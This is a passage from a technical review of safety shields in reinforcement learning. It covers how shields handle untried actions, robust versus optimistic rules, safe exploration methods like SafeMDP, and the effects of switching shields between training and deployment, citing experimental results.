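Cao and Bansal use the errors the world model makes while the robot is running. After each step, their shield compares the latent state it predicted with the one it infers from the new observation. It sets a radius around its next prediction based on the size of past errors, and uses the lowest V within that radius. When the predictions are accurate, the radius shrinks and the shield interferes less.

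The program adjusts the radius to keep the share of errors that fall outside it near a fixed target, 20% in the experiments. Each error outside the radius lowers the currently allowed share by 0.04, which widens the radius, and each error inside raises the allowed share by 0.01, which narrows it. These changes balance when one error in five falls outside. A cap, calibrated on whole trajectories in the same way as UNISafe's cutoff, limits the radius. The radius starts at this cap because the shield has no errors to learn from yet.

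The theorem for this method gives only a loose bound over short runs. With the settings from the robot-arm simulation, it guarantees with 95% probability that at most 47% of the prediction errors in a 100-step run fall outside the radius. It does not bound accidents.

The measured error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, and the shield steered away in time. Cao and Bansal also ran 480 trials with a real robot arm that tosses a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the arm jerked the tomato out suddenly, both their shield and UNISafe prevented most of the failures. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, about two-thirds of a second, UNISafe's score barely changed, and the best competing method rescued only half as many attempts as their shield. In a simulated task with altered timing, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled because it kept treating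 the situation as unfamiliar.

A shield that reacts only after an error works only if the agent survives the first one. In the slippery zone the agent still had room to turn, but an agent that moves sideways on the ledge may fall into the pit before the shield can measure anything. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) therefore trains the shield in advance against the worst disturbances that are plausible under the world model, instead of the average outcome, which makes it a latent version of a robust shield. In a test where tape on a robot's spatula changed how objects slid, this shield raised the success rates of two control policies more than a shield trained on average outcomes did, over 20 attempts with each policy.

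## How the rule shapes what is learned in training

The completions, probability ranges and unfamiliarity scores described so far are computed from data already recorded. During training, the shield also affects what data the agent records next. If it blocks "side" on the ledge, the next model will have no data on "side" there either, and the next shield will block it for the same reason.

### An action that never gets a trial

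Suppose a robust shield with the relative threshold starts from the 20 recorded attempts at "forward". "Forward" has a robust value of 0.683 and "side" has 0, so the shield blocks "side" and the agent goes forward on every visit. After a little over 200 attempts at the same success rate, the robust value of "forward" has risen to 0.85, and the cut-off has risen from 0.649 to about 0.81. "Side" still has no data, and it would now need 18 safe attempts in a row to pass, up from nine at the start.

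The violation sink produces the same loop, although there a single safe attempt would be enough to end it.

Brorholt and colleagues criticise the robust shield for failing to separate known danger from ignorance. It fails because it uses only the lower end of the range for each action's success rate. If an action has ended in the pit in all 20 attempts, its Clopper–Pearson range runs from 0 to 0.17, whereas an untried action's range runs from 0 to 1. The two ranges differ only at the upper end, which the shield ignores.

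The loop can reduce safety as well as reward. If "side" in fact always reached the goal, an agent confined to "forward" would fall about 100 times in 1,000 visits, and a few trials of "side" would have prevented most of those falls.

### Paying for knowledge with falls

The harmless completions break the loop, because the shield permits "side" until there is evidence against it. The agent then discovers dangerous actions by having accidents. Suppose a map has ten separate pits, each with four neighbouring tiles, and the agent never slips, so 40 different moves lead into a pit. A safety-game shield blocks each move after it first causes a fall. If the model keeps all the tiles separate, an agent that tries everything falls 40 times. If the model merges tiles that have a pit on the same side, four falls may be enough to block all 40 moves.

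A shield built on ranges needs more falls to learn the same thing. On the ledge, the optimistic shield blocked "side" only after the second fall. In a simulator, these falls only take up time. On a real robot, the designer has to decide how many are acceptable before the shield has learned anything.

### Seven tasks with a safe sink

In 2022, Waga and colleagues tested their permissive shield, which sends missing transitions to the safe sink, on seven tasks. They compared it with safe padding and with training without a shield. They trained 30 controllers for each combination of task and method, 630 in total. Each run stopped after a fixed number of training steps, between 100,000 and 500,000 depending on the task.

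In all seven tasks, the permissive shield had the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour on average. In a car-racing task, it had about 77% fewer than training without a shield and about 70% fewer than safe padding. The reduction was only about 20% in the task with two robots on a grid, where the average fell from 6,996 undesired episodes to 5,623. Those runs lasted 100,000 steps, so even the shielded agent had an undesired episode about every 18 steps.

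The racing result is partly due to the choice of safety rule. Waga and colleagues counted an accident when the car left the road and kept spinning, but they gave the shield a stricter rule that forbade staying off the road for consecutive steps. Staying off the road often precedes a spin but does no harm by itself. In a taxi task, they counted only the episodes in which the taxi broke, which happened at random when it hit a wall, but the shield's rule forbade hitting walls at all. The agent could therefore learn from near misses. A permissive rule for actions without data is much less risky when the designer can identify a less harmful event that tends to precede the serious one.

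During training, the program tested the controller every 10,000 steps and kept the version with the highest mean reward. In three of the seven tasks, the choice of method made little difference to the final controllers. The table shows the other four.

| Task | Mean reward: no shield | Safe padding | Permissive shield | Safe episodes: no shield | Safe padding | Permissive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
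| Taxi | −147.61 | −139.62 | −92.93 | 57% | 67% | 100% |
| Car racing | 375.53 | 509.25 | 622.07 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two robots on a grid | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 80% | 85% | 73% |
| Sidewalk | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 93% | 89% | 89% |

In the sidewalk task, a robot with a camera has to reach a goal without stepping into the road. The permissive shield led to the lowest rewards both there and on the grid. Waga and colleagues' explanation is that merging states made the shield block useful exploration. If so, the agent never learned about some actions because the shield kept blocking them, even though the shield sends missing transitions to a safe sink. The sink would not prevent this because it only covers missing transitions, and wrongly merging two states fills in a transition missing from one with a transition recorded in the other.

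Waga and colleagues did not compare their shield with one that uses the same merging but blocks unseen actions, so the experiments don't show how much the safe sink itself contributed. Counting episodes over a fixed number of steps also favours methods with longer episodes. Where an accident ends the episode, an agent that crashes early starts more episodes and has more opportunities to crash. Waga and colleagues also removed all randomness from the tasks except the environment moves that the shield can observe, so the results may not carry over to environments with randomness the shield can't observe.

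### Safe in the limit

Waga and colleagues also argue that their shield eventually becomes safe. They first prove that if the learned model abstracts the real system, any policy that follows the shield satisfies the safety rule, whatever the environment does. A model abstracts the real system if every sequence of moves possible in the system is also possible in the model and produces the same output.

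Training may never produce such a model, because the shield can keep the agent from recording some of the sequences that RPNI needs. Waga and colleagues reply that the model only has to be right about the actions the shield permits. A dangerous action cannot stay permitted forever, because the agent would eventually take it, record the violation and cause the next shield to block it.

The same reasoning does not apply to safe actions that the shield blocks by mistake. Suppose RPNI has merged a safe ledge with a dangerous one and the shield blocks "forward" on both. The agent never goes forward from the safe ledge, so it never records a result for that action that would contradict the merge. RPNI could separate the two ledges only if another action had different results on them. The argument therefore shows that the shield is safe in the limit, but not that it interferes as little as possible.

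The argument also depends on demanding conditions. Episodes must be long enough, and the agent's move and the environment's move must fully determine the output. The agent must keep exploring every permitted action, whereas most learning algorithms settle on a few as training goes on. Even if these conditions hold, the argument allows any finite number of accidents before the shield becomes safe.

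### Learning probabilities on a known graph

Brorholt and colleagues assume more prior knowledge, because their designer already has the transition graph. The agent can start episodes only from the initial state, so nobody can place it beside a hazard to collect data, and every violation during training counts. They want a safe final policy, a high reward and few accidents in training. They point out that the last aim competes with the other two, because an agent that avoids risk may miss a route that is both faster and safer.

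Their algorithm alternates between collecting data and updating the shield, by default every 1,000 episodes. They tested it in five simulated environments:

- **Aircraft:** keep a minimum vertical distance from another plane that changes altitude at random.
- **Antlion:** walk around a predator to a goal, with a growing chance of slipping towards the predator as the agent gets closer.
- **Sinkholes:** reach one of several goals without falling into a hole.
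- **Crossroads:** choose between a safe road and a better-paid but riskier one, then follow it for 100 steps.
- **Gravity:** visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it.

The experiments covered 21 configurations of the method, each run 100 times. In most environments, an agent trained with the method had about as many accidents during training as one with a shield computed from the true probabilities. An agent without a shield was generally less safe, even though it received a large penalty for each violation.

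The default shield is robust and uses "linearly updating intervals", which give the initial range the weight of five to ten observations. For example, starting from a range of 0 to 1, 18 successes in 20 attempts give a range of 0.60 to 0.93. These ranges have no statistical guarantee, but they become useful sooner than ranges based on Hoeffding's inequality, which sometimes stayed too wide for the shield to find enough actions above its threshold.

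A third estimator has no ranges and is in effect another completion. It adds nine imaginary observations of every outcome that the graph allows, so an untried action starts with all of them equally likely. If the graph shows that the untried action "side" can lead to the goal or the pit, its safety value is 0.5. "Forward", with 18 successes in 20, gets (18 + 9) / (20 + 18), or about 0.71. In one antlion run of 10,000 episodes, the agent with this estimator hardly left the area around its starting point. A likely reason is that the imaginary observations made slipping towards the predator look as common as moving normally.

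In the same environment, the agents with robust shields found the goal but kept to a few narrow paths. The unshielded agent and the agent whose shield used the true probabilities explored more freely around their routes.

### Exploring outside the shield

Brorholt and colleagues found that alternating between learning and shielding can fail because the agent never tries blocked actions and so never gathers data on them. They therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of steps, when it picks at random among all actions, including blocked ones. On the other steps it takes the permitted action with the highest expected reward. The agents of Tappler and colleagues explored only among permitted actions.

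To measure the effect, Brorholt and colleagues also trained agents that chose their random actions only from those the shield permitted. These agents eventually stopped trying anything new once the shield had found an acceptable route. In some environments this did not significantly change the reward, because the first route was good enough, but in antlion and gravity it kept the agent from discovering better routes.

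On the ledge, random exploration outside the shield picks "side" on 2.5% of visits. If "side" never leads to the pit, a robust shield with the relative threshold will permit it after about 20 attempts, which takes around 800 visits. If "side" leads to the pit half the time, those 20 attempts cause about ten falls, compared with two if the agent had gone forward instead. The agent gets out of the loop slowly and has accidents in the process, as it would under a permissive rule.

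The agent also keeps taking fatal actions after it has learned that they are fatal. Beside a pit, where one of four actions is fatal, it steps in on 1.25% of visits even after 1,000 recorded falls. A designer could avoid this by drawing the random action only from those that an optimistic shield would permit. This would keep untried actions available and exclude those with a clear record of failure. For future work, Brorholt and colleagues suggest a related approach that favours states and actions the agent has explored less.

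### How an early route becomes the safe one

The loop can also make the final policy less safe, as in the aircraft task, where the robust shield kept the agent on an imperfect early route. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent visits profitable states more often, so the ranges for those states narrow sooner and the states look safer than the alternatives. Optimistic shields avoid this because they let the agent try other routes until experience shows they are dangerous.

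The effect of the update interval fits this explanation. Each cell in the table gives the final policy's mean reward and its probability of an unsafe episode. The crossroads result was the same for every interval.

| Task | Update every 250 episodes | Every 500 | Every 1,000 | Every 1,500 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94, 12.9% | 14.99, 10.5% | 14.89, 8.3% | 14.81, 7.8% | 14.72, 7.0% |
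| Antlion | −10.74, 9.7% | −10.46, 11.0% | 5.27, 4.5% | 6.17, 3.7% | 6.06, 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71, 5.4% | 84.78, 4.1% | 57.05, 3.6% | 54.40, 3.6% | 57.93, 3.6% |
| Gravity | −2.32, 0.0% | 2.95, 1.9% | 8.27, 3.9% | 11.02, 3.5% | 12.92, 8.2% |

In the aircraft task, the risk fell steadily as the shield was updated less often. Before the first update, the robust shield mostly relies on its fallback, so the agent can move fairly freely. If that update comes after 250 episodes, the agent has seen only a few routes, and the shield may then restrict it to one of them. In antlion, the negative rewards at short update intervals suggest that many agents were confined before they had found the goal.

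This reading goes further than Brorholt and colleagues, who conclude only that no interval is best everywhere. Their experiment changes both the time of the first update and the number of later ones, so it doesn't show which matters. Delaying only the first update would be a simple test.

The gravity row shows the more familiar trade-off between reward and safety. With updates every 250 episodes, the final policy had no measurable risk but a negative reward. Less frequent updates led to higher rewards and, usually, more accidents. Updates also temporarily disrupt learning. In antlion, sinkholes and gravity, rewards dropped after the first update because the agent's available actions suddenly changed, then recovered as the agent adapted.

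A longer horizon makes a robust shield stricter, because uncertainty about each step adds up over more steps. When Brorholt and colleagues extended the horizon in the gravity task from 6 to 200 steps, the risk of the final policy fell from 47.1% to 1.5%, and its reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24. In crossroads, a horizon of 75 steps or fewer let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. With a horizon of 100 steps or more, the agent took the safe road.

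### Why some knowledge has to come first

Both kinds of rule have led to accidents in training, and no rule can guarantee avoiding them without prior knowledge. Suppose an agent starts in a state with m actions and has no information about any of them. Whatever its method, at least one action has a probability of 1/m or less of being chosen, because the probabilities add up to 1. If that action is the only safe one, the first step is fatal with probability at least 1 − 1/m, which is 75% for four actions.

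A different completion doesn't help, because it changes which actions the shield permits, not what those actions do. Waiting doesn't help either, because it is also an action and may be fatal. The same argument applies in every new state, unless the agent can infer something about the actions there from outcomes it has already seen.

Researchers who design safe exploration methods accept this limit. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) call keeping every visited state safe without prior knowledge "an impossible task". Bethell and colleagues, whose ADVICE shield starts only after 1,000 unprotected episodes, also write that training in an unknown environment unavoidably brings significant safety risks.

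If the agent starts in a region known to be safe, it can take its first step without danger and stay there indefinitely without an accident. But it learns nothing about states outside the region, because any action that leads out might be fatal. To explore further safely, it also needs knowledge that lets it treat data on one state-action pair as evidence about another. The agent can then learn about a blocked action from other state-action pairs while the shield keeps blocking it. This breaks the loop in which the shield blocks an action for lack of data and so never gets any, and it does so without a safety violation.

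The known graph of Brorholt and colleagues can provide a safe region of this kind. A designer can solve the safety game on the graph, and if the initial state is in the winning region, the agent can stay safe whatever the probabilities are. If every move might lead to a hazard, that region may be empty, and the agent then has to accept some risk from the start.

### Growing a safe region

SafeMDP, the algorithm of Turchetta and colleagues, expands a safe region step by step. The agent can measure a safety feature r(s), and every state it visits must have a value of at least c. The designer supplies a number L that limits how quickly the feature changes with distance. If the agent knows with high confidence that r(s′) is at least l(s′), a state s at distance d from s′ is safe whenever

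l(s′) − L · d ≥ c.

Suppose a robot needs ice at least 10 centimetres thick, and the thickness changes by no more than 1 centimetre per metre. If the ice under the robot is at least 14 centimetres thick, all the ice within 4 metres is safe to walk on. The robot can go to the edge of that circle, measure again and perhaps extend the safe region. The expansion stops where the ice is exactly 10 centimetres thick.

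SafeMDP also requires that the agent can reach each new state from the current region and has a safe way back. Among the states it may visit, the agent picks the most uncertain one that could enlarge the region if the measurement turned out well. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually finds all the states it could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. This takes more measurements when the safety feature is less smooth.

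In a test on a height map of a 120 by 70 metre area on Mars, the algorithm guided a simulated rover that had to avoid climbing steep slopes and entering a crater it could not leave. In 525 rounds of measurement, the rover explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move. A version that measured the most uncertain safe spot, whether or not that could enlarge the known safe region, was also safe but covered far less ground. The rover soon got stuck when it was not required to be able to return. With the safety threshold removed, it entered the crater and then attempted a slope that was too steep.

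The test supports the algorithm more than the theorem, which uses a safety margin that grows with the number of measurements. For a 5% chance of failure, the theorem's formula gives a margin of more than 480 standard deviations by round 525. The rover used about 1.4 standard deviations throughout, a choice that Turchetta and colleagues say aims at safety in each round rather than over the whole run. They also tuned their assumptions about the terrain until the exploration was both safe and productive. This is easy in a simulation, but on Mars the first bad setting might mean losing the rover.

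SafeMDP also needs to know where each action leads, and it assumes that transitions are deterministic. On the ledge, the agent does not know where "side" leads. A pit is also a sudden drop, so no realistic limit on how fast the ground changes would let SafeMDP certify the tile next to it as safe. SafeMDP therefore keeps the agent away from such places, much as a violation sink would, but it can allow the agent onto smooth ground that the sink would rule out.

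### Practising somewhere harmless

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) allows transitions to be unknown and random. Its example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet above the ground before walking on a high one. A given movement shifts the walker along either rope in the same way, so the walker can learn from the low rope what will happen on the high one.

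To express this, the designer tells the agent which state-action pairs are analogous and how closely. For a pair (s, a) and its analogue (s̃, ã), a function α matches each possible next state s′ with its counterpart, and a number Δ limits the difference:

Σ |P(s′ | s, a) − P(α(s′) | s̃, ã)| ≤ Δ, summed over all next states s′.

For identical ropes, Δ is 0. The bound could also help on the ledge if there were a practice ledge with a mattress in place of the pit, and the designer knew that Δ was at most 0.1, so that the chance of a fall differed by at most 0.05. If the agent then takes "side" 100 times on the practice ledge without falling, the Clopper–Pearson range for its success rate there starts at 0.96. The success rate on the real ledge is therefore at least 0.91, and a shield that tolerates a 10% risk could permit "side" there although nobody has tried it.

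Roderick and colleagues set a higher standard than such a threshold. They require the safe region to be closed, meaning that every state the agent could reach by a permitted action also has a permitted action. They object to methods that guarantee only a high probability of safety at each step, because an agent that runs long enough under such a guarantee will take a dangerous action. Even with a risk of one in 10,000 per step, an accident becomes more likely than not after about 7,000 steps.

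Roderick and colleagues' algorithm plans an optimistic route to the goal and follows it only once it can show that the route is safe. Until then, the agent tries safe state-action pairs analogous to the uncertain ones along the route. It therefore avoids exploring every safe part of the environment when only a few actions matter for the task. They prove that, with high probability, the agent stays safe throughout training and learns a nearly optimal safe policy.

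The proof relies on a good deal of prior knowledge. The agent starts in a region that the designer knows to be safe and in which it can travel between any two states. It also starts with information about which actions are immediately dangerous, though not about which ones lead to danger later. How much practice it needs depends partly on the smallest non-zero transition probability, much as ruling out a hidden outcome depended on p_min. The proof also requires the analogies to be correct. IOALERGIA in effect assumes an analogy with Δ = 0 when it merges two look-alike ledges, but only because the data contain no evidence that they behave differently.

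Experts can also write their knowledge directly into the shield. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) lets them specify in advance a shield that becomes more permissive as the agent gathers information. As with the other methods, the agent's safety depends on whether the experts' assumptions are correct. If the robot assumes that ice thickness changes by at most 1 centimetre per metre, but a warm current thins the ice by 5 centimetres within a metre, the robot will treat the ice above the current as safe and walk onto it.

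## Changing the rule between training and deployment

Tappler and colleagues use a lenient rule during training, which lets the agent gather data, and then a strict one, which keeps the finished agent away from actions it has never tried. Training runs in n rounds. After every round except the last, they complete the learned model with self-loops, the lenient rule. After round n they use the violation sink, the strict rule, and the shield computed from that model is permanent.

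One sentence in their description seems to contradict this. In it, they recommend the violation sink for the "exploration phase", although they have just rejected it for training because it would prohibit exploration. "Exploration phase" must be a slip for "execution phase", their term for running the trained agent without random actions. They recommend the sink because it blocks insufficiently explored behaviour, which makes sense only for an agent that has finished exploring.

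Each new shield comes only at the end of a round, so in round n the agent still trains under a self-loop shield. It never trains under the shield used in deployment.

### The grid-world experiments

Tappler and colleagues tested their method on 24 slippery grid maps, in three shapes with eight sizes each. On the zigzag maps, the straight route to the goal crosses slippery tiles beside pits. The slippery-shortcut maps offer short cuts past pits, and there is less slipping farther from the pits. On the wall maps, walls and pits block the shortest routes, and fewer tiles are slippery.

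Each agent trained for 30 rounds of 1,000 episodes, with λ = 0.95 and h = 2, and every experiment ran 30 times. Agents gained 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for falling, and lost half a point for each step. After every round, the agents played 1,000 test episodes without random actions, and the shielded agents kept their shields on.

The shield made almost no difference on the three smallest zigzag maps and the three smallest wall maps, but it helped on the larger ones. On the fourth zigzag map, the average return of the shielded agents rose above zero after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 15,000 for the unshielded agents. On the largest wall map, all 30 shielded agents reached the goal consistently after about 18,000 episodes, while the unshielded agents still did not after 30,000. The shielded agents also fell fewer times on these maps.

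On the slippery-shortcut maps, shielded and unshielded agents did about equally well at every size. Tappler and colleagues suggest that the pits there lie further from the best routes, so agents find safe paths without a shield.

The experiments don't show whether switching to the violation sink helped, because they compare agents with and without a shield but never compare the two completions. At most one of each agent's 30 tests, the last, can have used the sink. Measuring its effect would have required one more test of 1,000 episodes per agent, with the same policy and the other completion.

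### What the switch does to a finished policy

The violation sink cannot block an action for lack of data if the agent has often taken it in that state. It is also unlikely to block the action because of what comes next, since the actions the agent usually takes afterwards have also been tested. If those have kept the agent safe for h steps in the past, the action's safety value is close to 1. The exceptions are wrong merges and places where the records stop, such as the goal or the step limit.

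The switch therefore matters most in states the agent seldom visits, such as a tile it reaches only by slipping. By the end of training, Tappler and colleagues' agents picked a random action on about 2% of steps. With four permitted actions, each had a 0.5% chance per visit of being picked at random. At that rate, an action the agent doesn't favour has a 78% chance of staying untried after 50 visits, but less than a 1% chance after 1,000.

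If the agent's preferred action in a rarely visited state is untried, the final shield blocks it, and the agent falls back on a second choice that it has hardly practised. With the learning rate of 0.1 used in these experiments, each attempt moves an action's estimated reward only a tenth of the way towards the latest result. Suppose the agent has tried one permitted action worth 60 points twice, and another worth 20 points ten times. If both estimates started at zero, they are now about 11 and 13, so the agent picks the worse action.

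The agent can also get stuck. If the only tested move on a tile is into a wall, the final shield permits only that move, and an agent that no longer acts at random will repeat it until the episode ends. After 200 steps at half a point each, the agent has lost 100 points, almost exactly what it would have lost by falling immediately.

Switching the rule can also permit actions that were previously blocked. On the ledge, the self-loop shield permitted "side" and blocked "forward", and the violation sink does the opposite. If the agent still hasn't tried "side" when training ends, it has to go forward from then on, relying on whatever it learned before the self-loop shield blocked that action.

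The environment may also change after training, and no completion helps with that. Even a designer who keeps updating the shield has to wait for new records to outweigh old ones. Suppose "forward" failed 10 times in 1,000 attempts during training, and its true risk then rises to 20%. The pooled estimate passes 5% only after about 270 more attempts, including more than 50 failures. Discarding old records once the results start to shift would shorten the wait, but it would also leave some tested actions with no data again.

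### Policies that meet a different shield

The closest experimental evidence comes from studies of safety filters, as post-shields are usually called in robotics. These studies add or remove a whole filter instead of changing a completion, so they show how a mismatch between training and deployment affects policies, but not how large a mismatch a different completion would cause on a grid map.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) tested both directions with a simulated drone. The drone's task was to fly a figure of eight that reached slightly beyond the permitted area, so following it exactly would break the rules. The highest possible return was 250.

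| How the agent trained | Return with the filter | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 for each violation | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, light penalty for corrections | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, ten times that penalty | 210.7 | 210.7 |

Adding a filter to an agent trained without one reduced its return by about 10%, while removing the filter from an agent trained with it reduced return by 85%, unless a heavy penalty had taught the agent to avoid corrections. Without the filter, every agent broke the rules, including the one trained with the heavy penalty. The second row is encouraging for a switch from a lenient rule to a strict one, because a small penalty for violations closed most of the gap. The difference between 210.3 and 214.1 is also small compared with the spread between runs.

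The downside can be much larger when an opponent is involved. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which simulated four-legged robots try to reach a touchdown line without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. The researchers added a learned filter, only at deployment, to policies from four standard training methods. When both robots attacked, the share of games without a violation rose by up to 22.4 percentage points, and win rates changed by at most 7.4 points.

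In the version with one attacker and one defender, the best of these methods won 68.1% of its games without the filter and 46.0% with it, and stayed safe in about 69% either way. A policy trained with the same filter won 77.5% and stayed safe in 87.9%. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the filter keep proposing unsafe actions, so the filter intervenes often and disrupts their play. The exact size of the drop in wins is uncertain because the method's win rate without the filter varied widely between its five training runs.

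*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) notes that a designer may discard the shield once the agent has learned an optimal policy, or keep it as a monitor. Discarding it can be unsafe. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained teams of three simulated robots to cross an arena with four obstacles. With a standard learning algorithm, the filter prevented every collision in training. Without the filter, 98.3% of test episodes contained a collision, although every robot reached its goal.

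They give two reasons. The filter turned many unsafe proposals into the same safe action, so training credited those proposals with the safe action's good results. It also kept near-collisions out of the data, so the agent had no practice in getting out of them. To fix this, they generate near-collision states, compute the filter's action in each, and train the policy to imitate those actions. This reduced collisions to zero in 300 test episodes, but when the same policies controlled 16 robots, 7% of episodes still had a collision.

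Performance collapses similarly when an action mask is removed after training. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026), agents trained with an exact mask scored between 30 and 46 on the survival game Craftax with the mask and −0.9 without it. Most of the masked actions were useless rather than dangerous, so the drop reflects lost skill rather than accidents. The networks had never needed to learn when an action is possible. When Zabounidis and colleagues also trained networks to predict when actions are possible, the best design scored 43.2 using its own predictions as the mask.

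A designer who follows the two-phase scheme keeps a shield and mostly tightens it, so the milder losses in the first half of this evidence are the better guide to what to expect. The collapses show the risk in states where the final shield permits an action that the earlier ones blocked.

### Checks before deployment

A designer can check for these problems before deploying the permanent shield. The checks below follow from how the shields work, but nobody has validated them as a set.

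Coverage is the first thing to check, because every other result depends on it. The check replays recorded episodes through the model and counts how often the agent takes an action that has no data. These episodes have to be separate from the ones used to learn the model, or the count will always be zero. For instance, the designer can learn a trial model from rounds 1 to 29 and replay fresh test episodes played without random actions. If none of 1,000 such episodes contains an action without data, the Clopper–Pearson formula puts the true rate below about 0.4% of episodes. The count should also include episodes in which the shield loses track of the agent.

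A pair with some data may still have too little, so the designer should also compare how often each pair occurs in deployment and in the records. Gadipudi and colleagues use a similar ratio for states. They divide the share of time the deployed policy spends in a region by that region's share of the training data, and their constant C is the largest such ratio over all regions. Their bound on the probability of a collision grows in proportion to C. If the agent spends 2% of its steps in a region that supplies 0.01% of the data, C is at least 200. On a grid map, counting attempts per tile as well as per learned state helps catch false coverage.

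The next measurement is how often the shield overrules the policy. Even a low rate per step can affect most episodes. If the shield blocks the agent's first choice on 1% of steps, independently, 63% of 100-step episodes contain at least one block. A few states may also account for most of the blocks, and these are worth inspecting.

The designer should count states with no permitted action separately. With an absolute threshold, the designer can do this by recording how often the shield uses its fallback, as Brorholt and colleagues did. With a relative threshold, the designer should instead count the states where the best safety value is very low. The worst of these states would not appear in a log of blocked actions, because the shield blocks nothing when every value is zero.

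Finally, the designer should run the same policy from the same starting points under the last self-loop shield and under the final one, recording returns, violations and unfinished episodes separately. The return alone would not show whether an agent got stuck against a wall or fell into a pit, and measuring only success would have missed the collisions of Gadipudi and colleagues' robots. If the final shield lowers the return but not the number of violations, as happened in the attack-and-defence game, it is probably blocking the wrong actions.

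These runs need a simulator or close supervision because the policy may fail them. Replaying old episodes is safe, but it is informative only up to the first blocked action, since the agent would have reached different states after that.

### A last round of training under the final shield

The agent can adapt to the final shield by training under it for a while before deployment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives this some theoretical support by showing that training under a sufficiently permissive filter does not lower the performance an agent eventually reaches. A violation sink may not be permissive enough, because if the best route needs an untested action, the agent can at most learn the best of the remaining routes.

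The learning rule needs a small change, or this extra round may not help. Q-learning, the method Tappler and colleagues used, values an action by its immediate reward plus 0.9 times the highest score in the next state. In their version of the rule, that highest score can belong to any action, including a blocked one. Suppose the next state has a blocked action with a score of 80 and a permitted one with a score of 20. If moving there gives an immediate reward of −0.5, the rule values the move at 0.9 × 80 − 0.5 = 71.5, although it is really worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.5 = 17.5. The agent will prefer it to an alternative worth 50. More training doesn't correct the mistake, because the shield stops the agent from trying the blocked action and its score stays at 80. Taking the highest score from only the permitted actions solves the problem.

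The shield should stay fixed during this round. Updating it would re-merge the data and might change which actions are available. The agent would then again be deployed with a shield it had not trained under. After the round, the designer should repeat the checks, because the agent's routes may have changed.

With enough data at the start, a designer can use a robust shield like that of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues in both training and deployment, so that the agent always trains under the rule it will have to follow.

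### One switch or a gradual change

A designer could tighten the rule in stages instead of all at once. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and gradually raising the safety threshold, but they leave testing this to future work.

Researchers have used such schedules for other kinds of safety limit. *Safety Modulation* (2025) limits the total cost an agent may run up, where cost measures unsafe behaviour. If d is the final limit, the limit in epoch e is

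d′ = (η − (η − 1) · min(e, E) / E) · d,

which starts at η times the final value and falls in a straight line until epoch E. With d = 10, η = 3 and E = 100, the agent may run up a cost of 30 at first, 20 by epoch 50 and 10 from epoch 100 onwards. The paper gives two reasons for this. Early predictions of cost are unreliable, and an agent under a tight limit may settle in a safe region before it has explored enough.

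If only the threshold changes, a shield that stays optimistic would still permit untried actions at the end of the schedule, because their value of 1 passes every threshold unless a transition graph limits where they can lead. The designer also has to lower that value, for example by sending each untried action to the violation sink with probability q and to the safe sink otherwise. The action's safety value is then 1 − q, and q can rise from 0 to 1 during training.

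On the ledge, with λ = 0.95, the shield permits only "side" while q is below about 0.05, both actions up to about 0.15, and only "forward" after that. The middle stage is useful because the agent can try "side" without being forced to. But if q rises in equal steps over 30 rounds, this stage lasts only from round 3 to round 5. In any state with a perfectly safe tested action, the shield blocks every untried one from round 3 onwards. A steady increase in q would therefore end most exploration within the first tenth of training. To avoid this, the designer would have to keep q below 0.05 for most of the rounds, and in those safe states the shield would still switch from allowing untried actions to blocking them in a single step.

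A gradual change requires smaller adjustments from the agent, and it allows untried actions for longest where the tested ones are poor. But it also adds settings that nobody has tuned in published work, and each new shield can disturb learning again. A single switch allows exploration for longer and is easier to test because there is only one change to measure. No experiment has shown which works better, so a single switch followed by training under the fixed final shield is the more sensible starting point. A gradual schedule is worth trying if that training fails to restore the agent's return.

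The timing of the switch matters in either case. Tappler and colleagues switch after a fixed number of rounds, regardless of how good the model is. On their largest zigzag map, the number of falls still varied widely between shielded agents at the end of training. They suspect this was because some models had missed safety-relevant details. A designer who waited until held-out episodes rarely contained an unseen state-action pair would have trained those agents for longer.
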